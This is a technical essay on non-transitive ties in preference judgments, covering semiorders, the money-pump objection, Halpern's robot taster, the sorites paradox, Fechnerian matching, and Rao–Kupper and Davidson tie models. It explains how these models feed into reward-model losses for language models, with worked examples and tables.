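To prove the second axiom, suppose a beats b and c beats d at the chosen cut-off. If the person picks a over c at least half the time, strong stochastic transitivity makes P(a, d) at least as large as P(c, d), so a beats d. Otherwise, it makes P(c, b) at least as large as P(a, b), so c beats b. To prove the third axiom, suppose a beats b and b beats c, and take any d. If the person picks b over d at least half the time, a beats d. Otherwise, d beats c.

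The argument does not depend on where the cut-off is, so one set of probabilities produces a whole family of semiorders. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so the 60% cut-off applied earlier to responses scored 0, 0.3 and 0.6 is one choice among many. With a fourth response scored 0.9, the family looks like this:

| Cut-off | Score gap needed | Pairs that tie | Are the ties transitive? |
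|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | none | yes |
| 60% | 0.41 | neighbours | no |
| 65% | 0.62 | all but the best and worst | no |
| 75% | 1.10 | all | yes |

Raising the cut-off can turn a preference into a tie but never reverses it, so members of the family never rank two responses in opposite orders. However, two raters with the same underlying preferences but different cut-offs could report very different numbers of ties.

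Van Rooij and Kochari's experiments with drawings suggest that one person can use different cut-offs for different questions. In the second experiment, 31 online participants accepted that an object was "bigger" than others whenever there was any difference, but accepted that it was "big" less often when the difference was slight. The first experiment was the same except that each picture had one fewer object, and it found no such gap between the two words, so the effect depends on details of the display.

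Davis-Stober and colleagues consider another source of variation: changes in the person's preferences. Each answer reflects whichever semiorder the person has in mind at that moment. For four items, the observed rates of preference must then be an average over the 183 possible semiorders, which imposes 563 inequalities on the data. This allows researchers to test the theory on people who contradict themselves, even though almost everyone would fail a strict test of the axioms.

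Choice probabilities also present a difficulty for the view that indifference itself is not transitive. Under strong stochastic transitivity, "is equally likely to be chosen as" is an equivalence relation, so if a and b split evenly, and b and c split evenly, then a and c do too. Two people who agree about every probability can still disagree about whether indifference is transitive, depending on how they define it. Someone who defines it as an even split will say that it is transitive and that only the cut-off hid this, while someone who defines it as the absence of a reliable preference will say that it is not transitive and that no cut-off is correct.

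### The money-pump objection

People's indifference could be non-transitive without being rational. Machine learning textbooks still build transitive ties into the definition of rationality. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, call a preference consistent only if, whenever x is not better than z and z is not better than y, x is not better than y. They count the limit of discernibility that Luce described as a source of irrationality and model it as such. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues instead that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

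The best-known argument for the requirement is the money pump. A person holds cup 0 from Luce's row, the one with the least sugar. A trader offers cup 15 in exchange, and the person swaps because the two taste the same. The trader then offers cup 30 for cup 15, and the person swaps again for the same reason. Finally, the trader offers to return cup 0 in exchange for cup 30 and a cent. The person prefers cup 0 to cup 30, so they pay, and end up with the cup they started with and one cent less. The trader can repeat this until the person runs out of money.

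The usual reply is that indifference permits a swap but does not require one. A person who swaps only for something they prefer would have kept cup 0. If their preferences form a semiorder, every such swap raises the score by more than the threshold, so they can never return to an item they gave up. A person whose strict preferences run in a cycle can return to one, because they want each swap when the trader offers it.

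A critic can strengthen the argument by having the trader pay the person one cent for each of the first two swaps and then charge five cents for the return of cup 0. In each of the first two swaps the cups taste the same and the extra cent is obvious, so refusing looks perverse. A person who accepts all three offers loses three cents a round, and this time prefers every swap. A defender of semiorders can correctly answer that this person's preferences over combinations of coffee and money form a cycle, so they are not a semiorder. But for those preferences to form a semiorder, the person must turn down at least one of the three offers, each of which looks reasonable by itself. The defence is most convincing when the options differ on a single scale, and less so when the person discriminates more finely on one attribute than on another.

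Another reply relies on memory or foresight. Someone who can see where the swaps lead may refuse the first one, or use indirect comparison, which ranks cup 0 above cup 15 and cup 15 above cup 30. They would then accept a cent to take the worse cup only if the cent were worth more to them than the difference between the cups. This reply works against both versions of the pump, but anyone who gives it accepts that a transitive ranking should guide choices. The non-transitive ties then describe only what the person can tell by direct comparison.

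The objection holds even without the fee, because after two free swaps the person holds cup 30 and would rather have cup 0. The same could happen to a developer who replaces a language model whenever raters find the new version about as good as the current one. After enough replacements, raters may clearly prefer the original version. Comparing each candidate with the original version as well as the current one would catch this.

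## The view that only the reports are not transitive

Luce and his successors treated limited discrimination as part of preference itself. Halpern instead places it between what a person perceives and what the person reports. He uses the example of a robot taster to show how perceived sweetness can then be transitive even when answers of "same" are not.

### The robot taster

Halpern first imagines a sensor that never errs and reads in steps of ten grains, then lets it err by up to four grains. A cup with n grains can now give any reading between these two:

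lowest reading = ⌊(n − 4) / 10⌋
highest reading = ⌊(n + 4) / 10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. A cup with 12 grains may give a reading of 0 or 1, and so may a cup with 8. Halpern suggests this may happen because the sensor is unreliable, because the robot misreads it, or because three sweet cups have dulled the robot's perception so that 112 grains give a reading of only 10.

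The robot can compare cups only by their readings. Readings from two tastings of the same cup can differ by one, but not by more. Halpern therefore has the robot report "same" whenever two readings differ by at most one, since the cups could then contain equal amounts of sugar.

Cups with 5, 15 and 25 grains then form a non-transitive triple. Their readings are 0, 1 and 2 whatever the errors. The robot reports that the first two are the same and that the last two are the same. It also reports that the third is sweeter than the first. "Has the same reading as" is still an equivalence relation, and it puts each cup in a different class.

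The errors don't cause this triple. A perfectly reliable robot with the same rule would give the same three reports, so the errors only explain why a sensible robot would adopt the rule. But errors can also produce a triple without the rule. Suppose the robot reports "same" only when two readings are equal, and tastes both cups again for each comparison. Take cups with 5, 12 and 17 grains. When the robot compares the first two, it reads both as 0. When it compares the last two, it reads both as 1. When it compares the first and last, it reads the cup with 5 grains as 0 and the cup with 17 as at least 1, so it reports a difference. Raters who judge pairs separately may produce triples in both ways, and we can't tell which from their answers alone.

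Halpern writes that the robot will report cups at least eighteen grains apart as different. His own formula does not guarantee this. A cup with 6 grains can read 1 and a cup with 24 always reads 2, so the robot may call them the same. Eighteen grains guarantee only that the readings differ. For a guaranteed report of "different", the lowest reading of the sweeter cup must be at least two above the highest reading of the other. If the cups are d grains apart, this means

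⌊(n + d − 4) / 10⌋ − ⌊(n + 4) / 10⌋ ≥ 2

for every n. The hardest case is a cup for which n + 4 is a multiple of ten, such as the cup with 6 grains. There d − 8 must be at least 20, so d must be at least 28. At the other end, the robot is certain to report "same" only up to two grains, because cups with 13 and 16 grains can read 0 and 2.

| Difference in sugar | Robot's report |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 grains | always "same" |
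| 3 to 27 grains | depends on the cups and the errors |
| 28 grains or more | always "different" |

The slip does not damage Halpern's argument, which requires only that the reports change at some distance. The corrected figures fit the band between two thresholds that Hamburger and colleagues describe. The robot also never names the less sweet cup as sweeter, because errors can put that cup at most one reading ahead.

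### Tastings and cups

Halpern's main change is to treat "is perceived as sweeter than" as a relation between tastings rather than cups. A tasting is a cup together with the state of the taster, including the time and how many cups they have recently had. Each tasting has one reading, so sameness of reading is transitive among tastings. The same cup can give different readings in different tastings. In the example with 5, 12 and 17 grains, the robot tastes the middle cup twice and gets two different readings. One tasting matches the first cup and the other matches the third, so the two matches share no middle item and transitivity does not fail.

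A reward model receives a prompt and a response, but no information about the rater's state. Halpern's equivalence relation holds between tastings rather than cups, so it does not carry over directly to a model that scores only the response. The obvious way to get a score for each item is to average over the occasions on which it is judged.

Suppose the robot's error is equally likely to be any whole number from −4 to 4, an assumption added to Halpern's model. The robot always reads a cup with 15 grains as 1. It reads a cup with 16 grains as 2 when the error is +4 and as 1 otherwise, so the average reading is 1.11. The average rises by a ninth with each further grain until it reaches 2 at 24 grains. Because of the errors, averaging can separate cups that a single tasting usually would not. Cups with 14 and 15 grains still have equal averages, because the errors don't change the reading of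 either.

"Has the same average reading as" is an equivalence relation among cups, but it differs from sameness of perception. The cups with 15 and 16 grains have different averages but give the same reading eight times out of nine. If a reward score is an average over occasions, equal scores mean that the responses are equal on average, and scores can differ even when most raters see no difference on most days.

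The average is fair only if the occasions are comparable. If raters always saw one response after a run of bad ones, its average would be too high. Shuffling the order spreads these effects evenly only if each response appears in many comparisons, which is rare in reward datasets.

Counting wins, unlike averaging readings, can destroy transitivity. Suppose a rater comparing the three responses from the earlier example of a cycle cares only about accuracy in one mood, brevity in another and tone in a third, and is in each mood equally often. Each mood gives a transitive ranking, but over many occasions the rater prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each two times out of three. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, even though the rater never reports a tie or perceives two responses as the same in any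 mood.

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, explain when it is harmless to merge occasions. If the chance of an answer varies at random, the different chances can be averaged into one. Suppose a rater calls a pair "same" 90% of the time when tired and 60% when fresh, and is tired on a third of occasions. The overall chance is 0.9 × ⅓ + 0.6 × ⅔ = 70%, which for any one answer is the same as a constant 70%. But if the chance changes in a pattern over time, they hold that the time belongs in the description of the stimulus. This is similar to Halpern's tastings. A developer could add the rater's state to the reward model's input, but would still need one score per response to train a language model.

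### The sorites paradox

The row of coffee cups is a version of the sorites paradox, which is named after the Greek word for a heap and traditionally credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BCE. The paradox starts from two claims, that a million grains of sand make a heap and that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying the second claim 999,999 times implies that a single grain is a heap. Most writers reject the second claim, but this seems to commit them to an exact minimum number of grains for a heap.

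Halpern's answer uses a logic with two operators. A person "reports" a claim if it holds in every situation they consider plausible that fits their present state of mind. A claim is "definitely" true if the outside facts make it true whatever that state is. "This is a heap" is vague because it can be true without it being definite that the person would report it; they may call the same pile a heap on one occasion and not on another. Someone who watches the grains being removed one by one, and answers each time, must at some point stop calling the pile a heap, so the second claim fails. But it need not always fail at the same number of grains, because each question changes the person's state and the answer depends on that state. Halpern thinks people accept the claim because they imagine being asked for the first time and then again after one grain is removed. He suspects that they would give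 the same answer both times in that situation.

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov separate the puzzle about heaps from the puzzle about ties. In the heap puzzle, a person classifies piles one at a time. If each pile has one fixed answer and neighbouring piles always get the same answer, the first and last piles must get the same answer, however the person understands "heap". In the tie puzzle, the person judges pairs, and no contradiction arises. A series in which all neighbours are the same but the ends differ is possible if "same" means "close enough", as with response lengths within ten words of each other, but impossible if it means an exact match in some respect.

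When people rate single responses, say from 1 to 5, "has the same rating as" is transitive as long as each response keeps one rating. The answers about heaps work the same way. Ties in pairwise answers may not be transitive, so a developer who turns those answers into scores has to add an assumption.

### Matching as a property of many answers

A second argument for transitivity comes from mathematical psychology. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2021), in *Fechnerian Scaling*, reject both Luce's description of the problem and the idea that a single answer of "same" establishes a match. People answer differently when they see the same pair again, and they sometimes call two identical items different. Dzhafarov and Colonius therefore compute whether two items match from the probabilities of the answers over many trials.

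Their other objection is that two items in a comparison always differ in position, either left and right or first and second. Because position can affect how an item looks, they treat identical items in different positions as separate stimuli.

Position alone can create a non-transitive triple. Suppose a rater perceives quality perfectly but adds a bonus of 1 to the left-hand response, and responses a, b and c have qualities 0, 1 and 2. With a on the left and b on the right, both seem worth 1, so the rater reports a tie. With b on the left and c on the right, both seem worth 2, so the rater reports another tie. With a on the left and c on the right, c wins by 2 to 1. Anyone who ignores position finds a non-transitive triple, although this rater has no threshold. If we treat the same response on the left and on the right as two separate items, the two ties do not form a chain, because b was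 on the right when it tied with a and on the left when it tied with c.

Dzhafarov and Colonius define an item's match according to the question people are asked. If people must say which item is greater, the match is the point where the answers split evenly. If they answer "same" or "different", the match is the item in the other position that they least often call different from the first. Their invented example is read here as weights in the left and right hands. Each number is the chance that a person judges the two weights to be different, and bold marks the lowest in each row.

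| | Right 1 | Right 2 | Right 3 | Right 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | **0.3** | 0.4 |
| Left 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | **0.2** |
| Left 3 | 0.2 | **0.1** | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Left 4 | **0.1** | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Every bold number is also the lowest in its column. For example, Left 1 matches Right 3, and Right 3 matches Left 1. Dzhafarov and Colonius call this property regular minimality. It means that each item has exactly one match in the other position and that matching is mutual. Before applying it, they merge any items in the same position that people treat identically in every comparison. The table would lack this property if the chance for Left 4 and Right 2 were 0.05 instead of 0.3. Right 2 would still be the best match for Left 3, but the best match for Right 2 would be Left 4.

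Regular minimality rules out a sorites series. Suppose a chain starts with Left 1, whose match is Right 3. The next item must be on the left and match Right 3, but only Left 1 does, so the chain alternates between the same two weights however long it gets. Because there are only two positions, the first and last items can be compared only if they are on opposite sides, and then they are the two weights that match.

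For three or more positions, Dzhafarov and Colonius replace regular minimality with two conditions. First, for any item and any two other positions, there are items in those positions such that all three match one another. Second, if two items in the same position share a match, they match all the same things. Suppose a in the first position matches b in the second, and b matches c in the third. By the first condition, b matches some a* in the first position and some c* in the third, which also match each other. Since a and a* both match b, they are interchangeable by the second condition, and so are c and c*. Because a* matches c*, a must match c.

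### How much the definitions do

The table of weights also shows that whether matching is transitive depends on how a match is defined. Suppose two weights match whenever people call them different less than 35% of the time. Left 2 then matches Right 2 (0.3), Right 2 matches Left 3 (0.1), and Left 3 matches Right 1 (0.2), but Left 2 does not match Right 1, because people call them different half the time. This definition brings back the sorites series, although nobody's perceptions or answers have changed. The lowest point is a less arbitrary choice than 35%, which is a good reason to prefer it, but Luce could reply that he meant something else by indifference.

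In their chapter, Dzhafarov and Colonius make regular minimality part of the definition of the functions they study, and they do not claim that real data satisfy it. They note that data sometimes violate it, in which case software for their method lets the user designate the matching pairs and replace the resulting negative values with zero. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov cite experiments by Dzhafarov and Perry to support the claim that people's judgments satisfy the property.

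Combining this kind of matching with a latent score raises a further difficulty. Many models assume that each item produces a noisy impression and that people answer "same" when two impressions are close enough. Psychologists call them Thurstonian, after Thurstone, who introduced them in the 1920s. Suppose the noise is greater for better responses. The best match for a response on the left is then a slightly worse response on the right, because the reduction in noise outweighs the small loss in closeness. The best match for that response is a slightly worse one on the left, and so on. Matching is no longer mutual, and a chain of matches drifts toward worse responses.

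Dzhafarov and Colonius prove more generally that if the noise changes smoothly from item to item, a Thurstonian model cannot satisfy regular minimality and also allow some matched pairs to be easier to call "different" than others. They report that experiments generally find this variation among matched pairs. A model in which the chance of a tie depends only on the gap between two scores avoids the conflict by giving all equally scored pairs the same chance of a tie. That may be a fair approximation for short answers to similar questions, but it is less plausible for a dataset that mixes one-line answers with long proofs.

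Two stimuli can also match without looking the same. *What Fechner could not do*, a study of brightness perception, notes that participants may set a match but insist that the two stimuli do not look identical. This may happen when a change in one physical quantity alters more than one perceived quality. If the closest available match for a poem were a program, the definition would pair them even if every rater called them different. Equal scores from a reward model likewise do not show that two responses seem the same to raters.

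Halpern's model assumes that readings one apart count as the same. He does not derive this rule, but calls it reasonable because such readings could have come from equal cups. The rule makes sense for a robot designed to avoid calling equal cups different. A robot designed to find the sweeter cup should use every difference in readings, because a higher reading is some evidence of more sugar. For example, cups with 5 and 15 grains always read 0 and 1, so this robot would always find the sweeter one, while Halpern's would always call them the same. Which robot human raters resemble more probably depends on their instructions.

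The model also does not show that perception is transitive. Halpern assumes that a perception is something like a sensor reading, and sameness of readings is transitive because readings are numbers. If the taster's state includes the time and every cup drunk so far, no two tastings share a state, so "has the same state as" is an equivalence relation only trivially, with each tasting in its own class. Halpern claims only that perceived sweetness "can be taken to be transitive", which is enough to block the inference from non-transitive answers to non-transitive perceptions. Showing that perceptions are transitive would require evidence about them other than answers of "same".

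### Whether looking the same is transitive

Philosophers have debated the same question about colours and other appearances. Nelson Goodman, Michael Dummett, Crispin Wright and David Armstrong (not the economist) all held that looking the same is not transitive. The usual example is a row of colour patches running from red to orange in which nobody can tell adjacent patches apart, a visual counterpart of Luce's coffee cups.

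Delia Graff (later Delia Graff Fara) is one of the few who defend the transitivity of looking the same. A simple argument for her side is that if two patches look the same, there is a way they both look. If the second patch also looks the same as a third, those two share a look as well. If the second patch has only one look, all three share it, so the first and third look the same. Her opponents then have to explain how a patch with only one look can look the same as two others that look different from each other.

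Diana Raffman's work on vagueness suggests that a patch may have more than one look, at different moments. In her account, as Halpern describes it, people who judge two neighbouring patches together put both in the same category, but they may call a patch red when they see it beside its redder neighbour and orange when they see it beside the other one. Halpern agrees that this is likely and fits it into his model by including the neighbouring patch in the viewer's state. If looks shift in this way, each comparison can be accurate without all the patches in the row sharing one look. The corresponding worry for a reward model is that a response has no fixed quality for raters to perceive, because how good it seems depends on the response beside it.

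Van Rooij (2011), in *Vagueness, Tolerance and Non-Transitive Entailment*, defends the opposing view that similarity itself is non-transitive, as it is in a semiorder. He keeps the principle that someone not visibly shorter than a tall person is also tall. To avoid concluding that everyone is tall, he gives up the assumption that valid steps of reasoning always remain valid when chained together. He also criticises philosophers who explain the paradox by shifts of context. Some of them count two items as similar only if no third item distinguishes them. Critics such as Timothy Williamson find this notion unnatural because it distinguishes items that look the same side by side. Van Rooij argues that appealing to changing context does not rescue it. If the context keeps shifting along the whole row of people, the contradiction returns at the end. If it stops shifting somewhere, a sharp boundary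 appears between two people who look equally tall.

This objection is weaker against a reward model, because a developer does not need scores to capture what people ordinarily mean by "looks the same". A score that separates responses raters call equal is useful if the separation predicts the raters' other choices.

Silk's *Comparative Vagueness* raises a harder problem for the view that only the reports are not transitive. He argues that a comparison can be vague because it is unclear how much of a property makes a difference, even when nobody has trouble perceiving or measuring that property. Suppose an editor brightens a dim photo in steps of 0.1%. The version that is 15% brighter is prettier than the original, but the editor may deny that any single step makes the photo prettier. The editor knows the exact brightness of every version, so a noisy sensor does not explain the answer. Halpern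 could reply that each step makes the photo slightly prettier and that the editor declines to mention it. But the editor might sincerely hold that 0.1% makes no difference to prettiness. The threshold would then be part of the judgment and would remain even if perception were perfect.

Judgments about language model responses often seem more like the photo example than the coffee example. A rater can see that one answer contains an extra example and still judge that it is no better. If ten such examples would make it better, the ties are non-transitive, and using a more attentive rater will not remove them.

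## How a reporting threshold is built into a reward model

A developer can add a reporting threshold to a reward model without deciding whether the threshold comes from the rater's perception, as in the coffee example, or judgment, as in the photo example. The model still gives each response one latent score. Only the formula that converts a difference in scores into an answer changes, to cover three answers instead of two.

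### The Rao–Kupper model

The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published the standard version of the threshold model in 1967. They reasoned that some judges cannot perceive small differences, so a judge will declare a tie when the difference they observe is below a threshold (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*).

Let d be the score of a minus the score of b. The rater observes d plus some noise. The noise has a logistic distribution, which means that its chance of being below any value x is σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The rater prefers a if the noisy difference is above a threshold t, prefers b if it is below −t, and otherwise answers "same". To get a preference for a, the noise must exceed t − d, which has a chance of 1 − σ(t − d), or σ(d − t). The three answers therefore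 have these chances:

P(a over b) = σ(d − t)
P(b over a) = σ(−d − t)
P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − t) − σ(−d − t)

With t = 0 there are no ties and the Bradley–Terry model remains. Some algebra gives another form of the last line:

P(tie) = (exp(2t) − 1) × P(a over b) × P(b over a)

The threshold t is the gap at which the rater states a preference for the better item half the time. It can be larger than the just noticeable difference if the rater is cautious. If "noticing" means picking the better item in three forced choices out of four, the just noticeable difference under the Bradley–Terry model is log 3, or about 1.10. Suppose t = 1.5 and the rater's forced choices follow the same noisy difference. At a gap of 1.5, the rater would pick the better item 82% of the time when forced to choose, but would state a preference for it only 50% of the time when allowed to report a tie.

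The model applies wherever judges may not see a difference. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley--Terry Models with Ties* (2024) uses it to analyse judges' comparisons of the level of honour-based abuse in pairs of local areas. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) considers it as an alternative to counting ties as half-wins.

### A non-transitive triple from a single score

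Suppose responses a, b and c have scores 0, 1 and 2, and the threshold is 1.5. The chances of each answer are:

| Pair | Gap | Higher-scored response preferred | Tie | Lower-scored response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| b and c | 1 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| a and c | 2 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The most likely answers are a tie for a and b, a tie for b and c, and a preference for c over a. These form a non-transitive triple from a single set of scores, as the 60% cut-off on choice probabilities did earlier. If the noise is independent across comparisons, the chance of getting all three answers is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.62, or about 19%, which is higher than for any other combination.

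At this threshold, a tie is the most likely answer up to a gap of about 1.40. Three evenly spaced scores are therefore most likely to produce ties between neighbours and a preference between the outer two when neighbours are between 0.70 and 1.40 apart. If they are closer, all three pairs will most likely tie, and if they are further apart, the rater will most likely state all three preferences. When t is below log 2, or about 0.69, a tie is never the most likely answer, even for two responses with equal scores, though non-transitive triples can still occur by chance.

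Halpern could interpret t as a rule for reporting, like his robot's rule that adjacent readings count as the same. Luce could interpret it as a limit on preference itself. Both interpretations would give the same formula and fitted scores, so a good fit does not favour either one.

### Davidson's model

Roger Davidson's 1970 model produces ties without a threshold. He started from Luce's choice rule, under which the chance that the rater prefers a to b, divided by the chance that the rater prefers b to a, equals the ratio of a's strength to b's. The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule. In the example above, b is exp(1), or 2.7, times as strong as a, but the rater is 5.0 times as likely to prefer b as to prefer a.

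Davidson kept Luce's rule and added the requirement that the chance of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference chances, which is the square root of their product. In the form used by Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, two items with strengths p(a) and p(b) have outcomes in these proportions:

a over b : b over a : tie = p(a) : p(b) : δ × √(p(a) × p(b))

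The parameter δ sets how common ties are, and two items of equal strength tie with chance δ / (2 + δ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives

P(a over b) = exp(d/2) / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + δ)
P(tie) = δ / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + δ)

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) calls this a "gated" model. A gate determines whether the rater gives a verdict at all, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry choice determines which verdict. With δ = 2 and a gap of 1, the rater gives a verdict in 53% of comparisons and picks the better response in 73% of those verdicts, which is 39% of all comparisons.

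Davidson's model can also make a non-transitive triple the most likely outcome. With δ = 2 and scores 0, 1 and 2 again, neighbouring items tie with probability 0.47, which is higher than the probability of either preference. The rater prefers c to a with probability 0.53 and reports a tie with probability 0.39. Non-transitive ties therefore do not prove that raters have a reporting threshold.

### Comparing the tie curves

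In both models, ties are most common when the two scores are equal and become rarer as the gap grows. In the next table, δ is 3.48, so that responses with equal scores tie as often as in the Rao–Kupper model with t = 1.5. The last column shows Davidson's model with every gap doubled.

| Gap | Tie chance, Rao–Kupper | Tie chance, Davidson | Tie chance, Davidson with the gap doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
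| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Ties seem to persist over much wider score gaps in Davidson's model than in Rao and Kupper's. At large gaps d, the probability of a tie falls in proportion to exp(−d/2) in Davidson's model and exp(−d) in Rao and Kupper's. But a fitted score has no fixed unit, so fitting Davidson's model can spread the scores out, and the two curves then nearly coincide. Tie frequency is therefore a poor guide to which model is right. Upsets, in which a rater prefers the lower-scored response, are more informative. At a gap of 2, the Rao–Kupper model predicts upsets 2.9% of the time, while Davidson's model with the gap doubled predicts 1.2%. A developer would need many comparisons to tell those rates apart.

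Another option is to learn the curve from the data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) assumes only that the chance of winning never falls as the score gap grows. The fitted curve can be flat at 50% over a range of gaps, so the model can predict an even split between two responses with different scores. These predicted even splits need not be transitive, because two gaps inside the flat range can add up to one outside it. The paper interprets such a tie as a sign that the data are too sparse to rank the pair, which is different from a rater seeing no difference. It recommends ranking items by their predicted results against all the others instead of by their scores. This is similar to the indirect comparison used for semiorders.

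### The loss for a reward model

A reward model with a threshold uses one loss for stated preferences and another for ties. In both, d is the model's score for one response minus its score for the other, and in the loss for a preference the chosen response comes first:

loss for a preference = log(1 + exp(t − d))
loss for a tie = log(1 + exp(t − d)) + log(1 + exp(t + d)) − log(exp(2t) − 1)

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Rao–Kupper model gives to the rater's answer. The network's architecture does not change. The threshold is one extra number, which the developer can fix in advance or train with the network.

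The loss for a preference is the same as Llama 2's margin loss with a constant margin of t. Llama 2's developers chose the margin, whereas the threshold in the tie loss is fitted to the data. A larger t makes ties more likely and stated preferences less likely, and training balances the two. If the dataset contains no ties, only the stated preferences affect t, and its best value is zero. A developer who sets t by hand for such a dataset is only adding a margin to the loss.

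Developers often set the threshold by hand. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) use 0.5 in *TODO*, at which evenly matched responses tie only 24% of the time. Chen and colleagues assume that such responses tie half the time, which requires t = log 3, or δ = 2 in Davidson's model. Both groups apply the losses to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats changes in the language model's probabilities as the reward.

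The tie loss is still lowest when the two scores are equal, as under the half-win rule. When t = 1.5 and the scores are one unit apart, it pulls them together slightly harder than the half-win rule does, with a slope of 0.30 against 0.23. The biggest change is in the loss for stated preferences, which pushes the scores apart more strongly until the gap is well past the threshold. At larger thresholds, the tie loss is also nearly flat over a wide range of gaps. At t = 5, its slope at a gap of 1 is under 0.02, so a tie is hardly any evidence that the responses are equal.

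Davidson's tie loss has a closer connection to the half-win rule:

loss for a tie = log(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + δ) − log δ

The half-win loss for a tie is log(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2)). As δ approaches zero, the slope of Davidson's tie loss approaches that of the half-win loss, and his loss for a preference approaches the Bradley–Terry loss. In effect, the half-win rule fits Davidson's model as if ties were extremely rare, even when they make up a quarter of the data.

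Davidson's model and half-wins still rank items in the same order in a balanced dataset, where raters compare every pair equally often. Firth and colleagues point out that Davidson's model then ranks items by points, with two for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of δ. Anyone who wants only a ranking from such data can ignore δ, but it affects the gaps between scores and the predicted number of ties.

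### One small dataset fitted in three ways

Suppose raters compare a, b and c in pairs many times, with the same number of comparisons for each pair. They always call a and b the same, call b and c the same, and prefer c to a.

The half-win rule gives the same scores as in the earlier fit with one answer per pair, so it again predicts that raters choose b over a 68% of the time, although they never state that preference. It also predicts that they choose c over a only 82% of the time, although they always do.

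If the developer drops the ties, only the preferences for c over a remain. Training keeps widening the gap between their scores, and b no longer appears in the data. The score of b then depends on what the network has learned from other responses, and could fall above c or below a.

A threshold model can fit the raters' answers as closely as we like. If responses a, b and c have scores of 0, 10 and 20 and the threshold is 15, neighbours tie with probability 0.993, and raters prefer c to a with the same probability. Doubling the scores and the threshold raises both probabilities to 0.99995. Davidson's model can fit just as well if δ grows with the gaps between scores.

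| Fit | b preferred to a | a and b tie | c preferred to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' answers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ties as half-wins | 0.68 | not modelled | 0.82 |
| Ties dropped | undetermined | not modelled | approaches 1 |
| Threshold fixed at 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Threshold fixed at 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Threshold 15, scores 10 apart | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The rows with a fixed threshold show the best scores for that value of t. At t = 0.5, the model predicts that raters will usually prefer b to a, although they always called the two the same. Adding a threshold is not enough if its value is badly wrong for the raters.

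When the model fits the training answers perfectly, doubling the scores and the threshold always lowers the loss a little, so training never reaches a best value. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that this happens whenever some setting of the scores and thresholds puts every training answer in its correct range. They add a penalty on the squared size of the thresholds. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) fits Davidson's model to experts' comparisons of paintings and estimates the tie parameter along with the scores. It also penalises scores that move away from the experts' separate ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Real raters contradict themselves, which also stops the scores and threshold from growing. However, a large neural network may be able to memorise even contradictory-looking answers if each pair appears only once.

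### What forced choices do to the gaps

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, ask what happens if raters follow the Rao–Kupper model but the interface makes them choose. They assume that a rater who would have answered "same" picks at random. The chance of choosing a is then P(a over b) plus half of P(tie), so on average forced choices are equivalent to half-wins. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives gaps that are too small:

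fitted gap = d + log((2θ + (1 + θ²) × exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ × exp(−d))), where θ = exp(t)

With t = 1.5, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.62 and a true gap of 2 becomes 1.37. The order stays the same and no gap shrinks by more than 0.86, but small gaps shrink proportionally more. Liu and colleagues propose building this correction into the loss when the data contain no ties. The developer then has to get the threshold from another source.

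The formula is exact only when each pair is considered separately. With true scores of 0, 1 and 2, the fitted gaps would have to be 0.62, 0.62 and 1.37, but the two smaller gaps add up to about 1.25. The best single set of Bradley–Terry scores puts neighbours about 0.66 apart. The formula also depends heavily on the assumption that raters who would report a tie pick at random. If they instead choose according to the noisy difference they observed, forced choices follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula and the fitted gaps are correct.

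### Several thresholds for graded answers

Interfaces that ask how much better a response is need more than one threshold. The ordered logit, a common statistical model for answers that fall in order, divides the line of possible noisy differences into ranges, one for each answer. Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to reward models. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", then

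P(grade k or stronger) = σ(d − tₖ)

and the chance of one particular grade is the difference between two such values. For example, let the thresholds be 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with their negatives for preferences the other way. At a gap of 1, raters answer "same" 20% of the time, "slightly better" 24%, "better" 26% and "much better" 12%. The remaining 18% are preferences for the lower-scored response. With only one threshold on each side, the ordered logit is the Rao–Kupper model.

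The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's answer. To keep the thresholds in order, Afsharrad and colleagues set each one to the previous one plus the exponential of a trainable number, since an exponential is always positive. They also try a loss that adds a penalty for every threshold the score gap is on the wrong side of, and that isn't based on a full probability model.

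One objection is that the usual ways of handling grades do not model how raters assign them. Llama 2's margins, for example, are numbers that a developer must choose again whenever the scale changes. The ordered logit instead estimates the distance between "slightly better" and "better" from the data.

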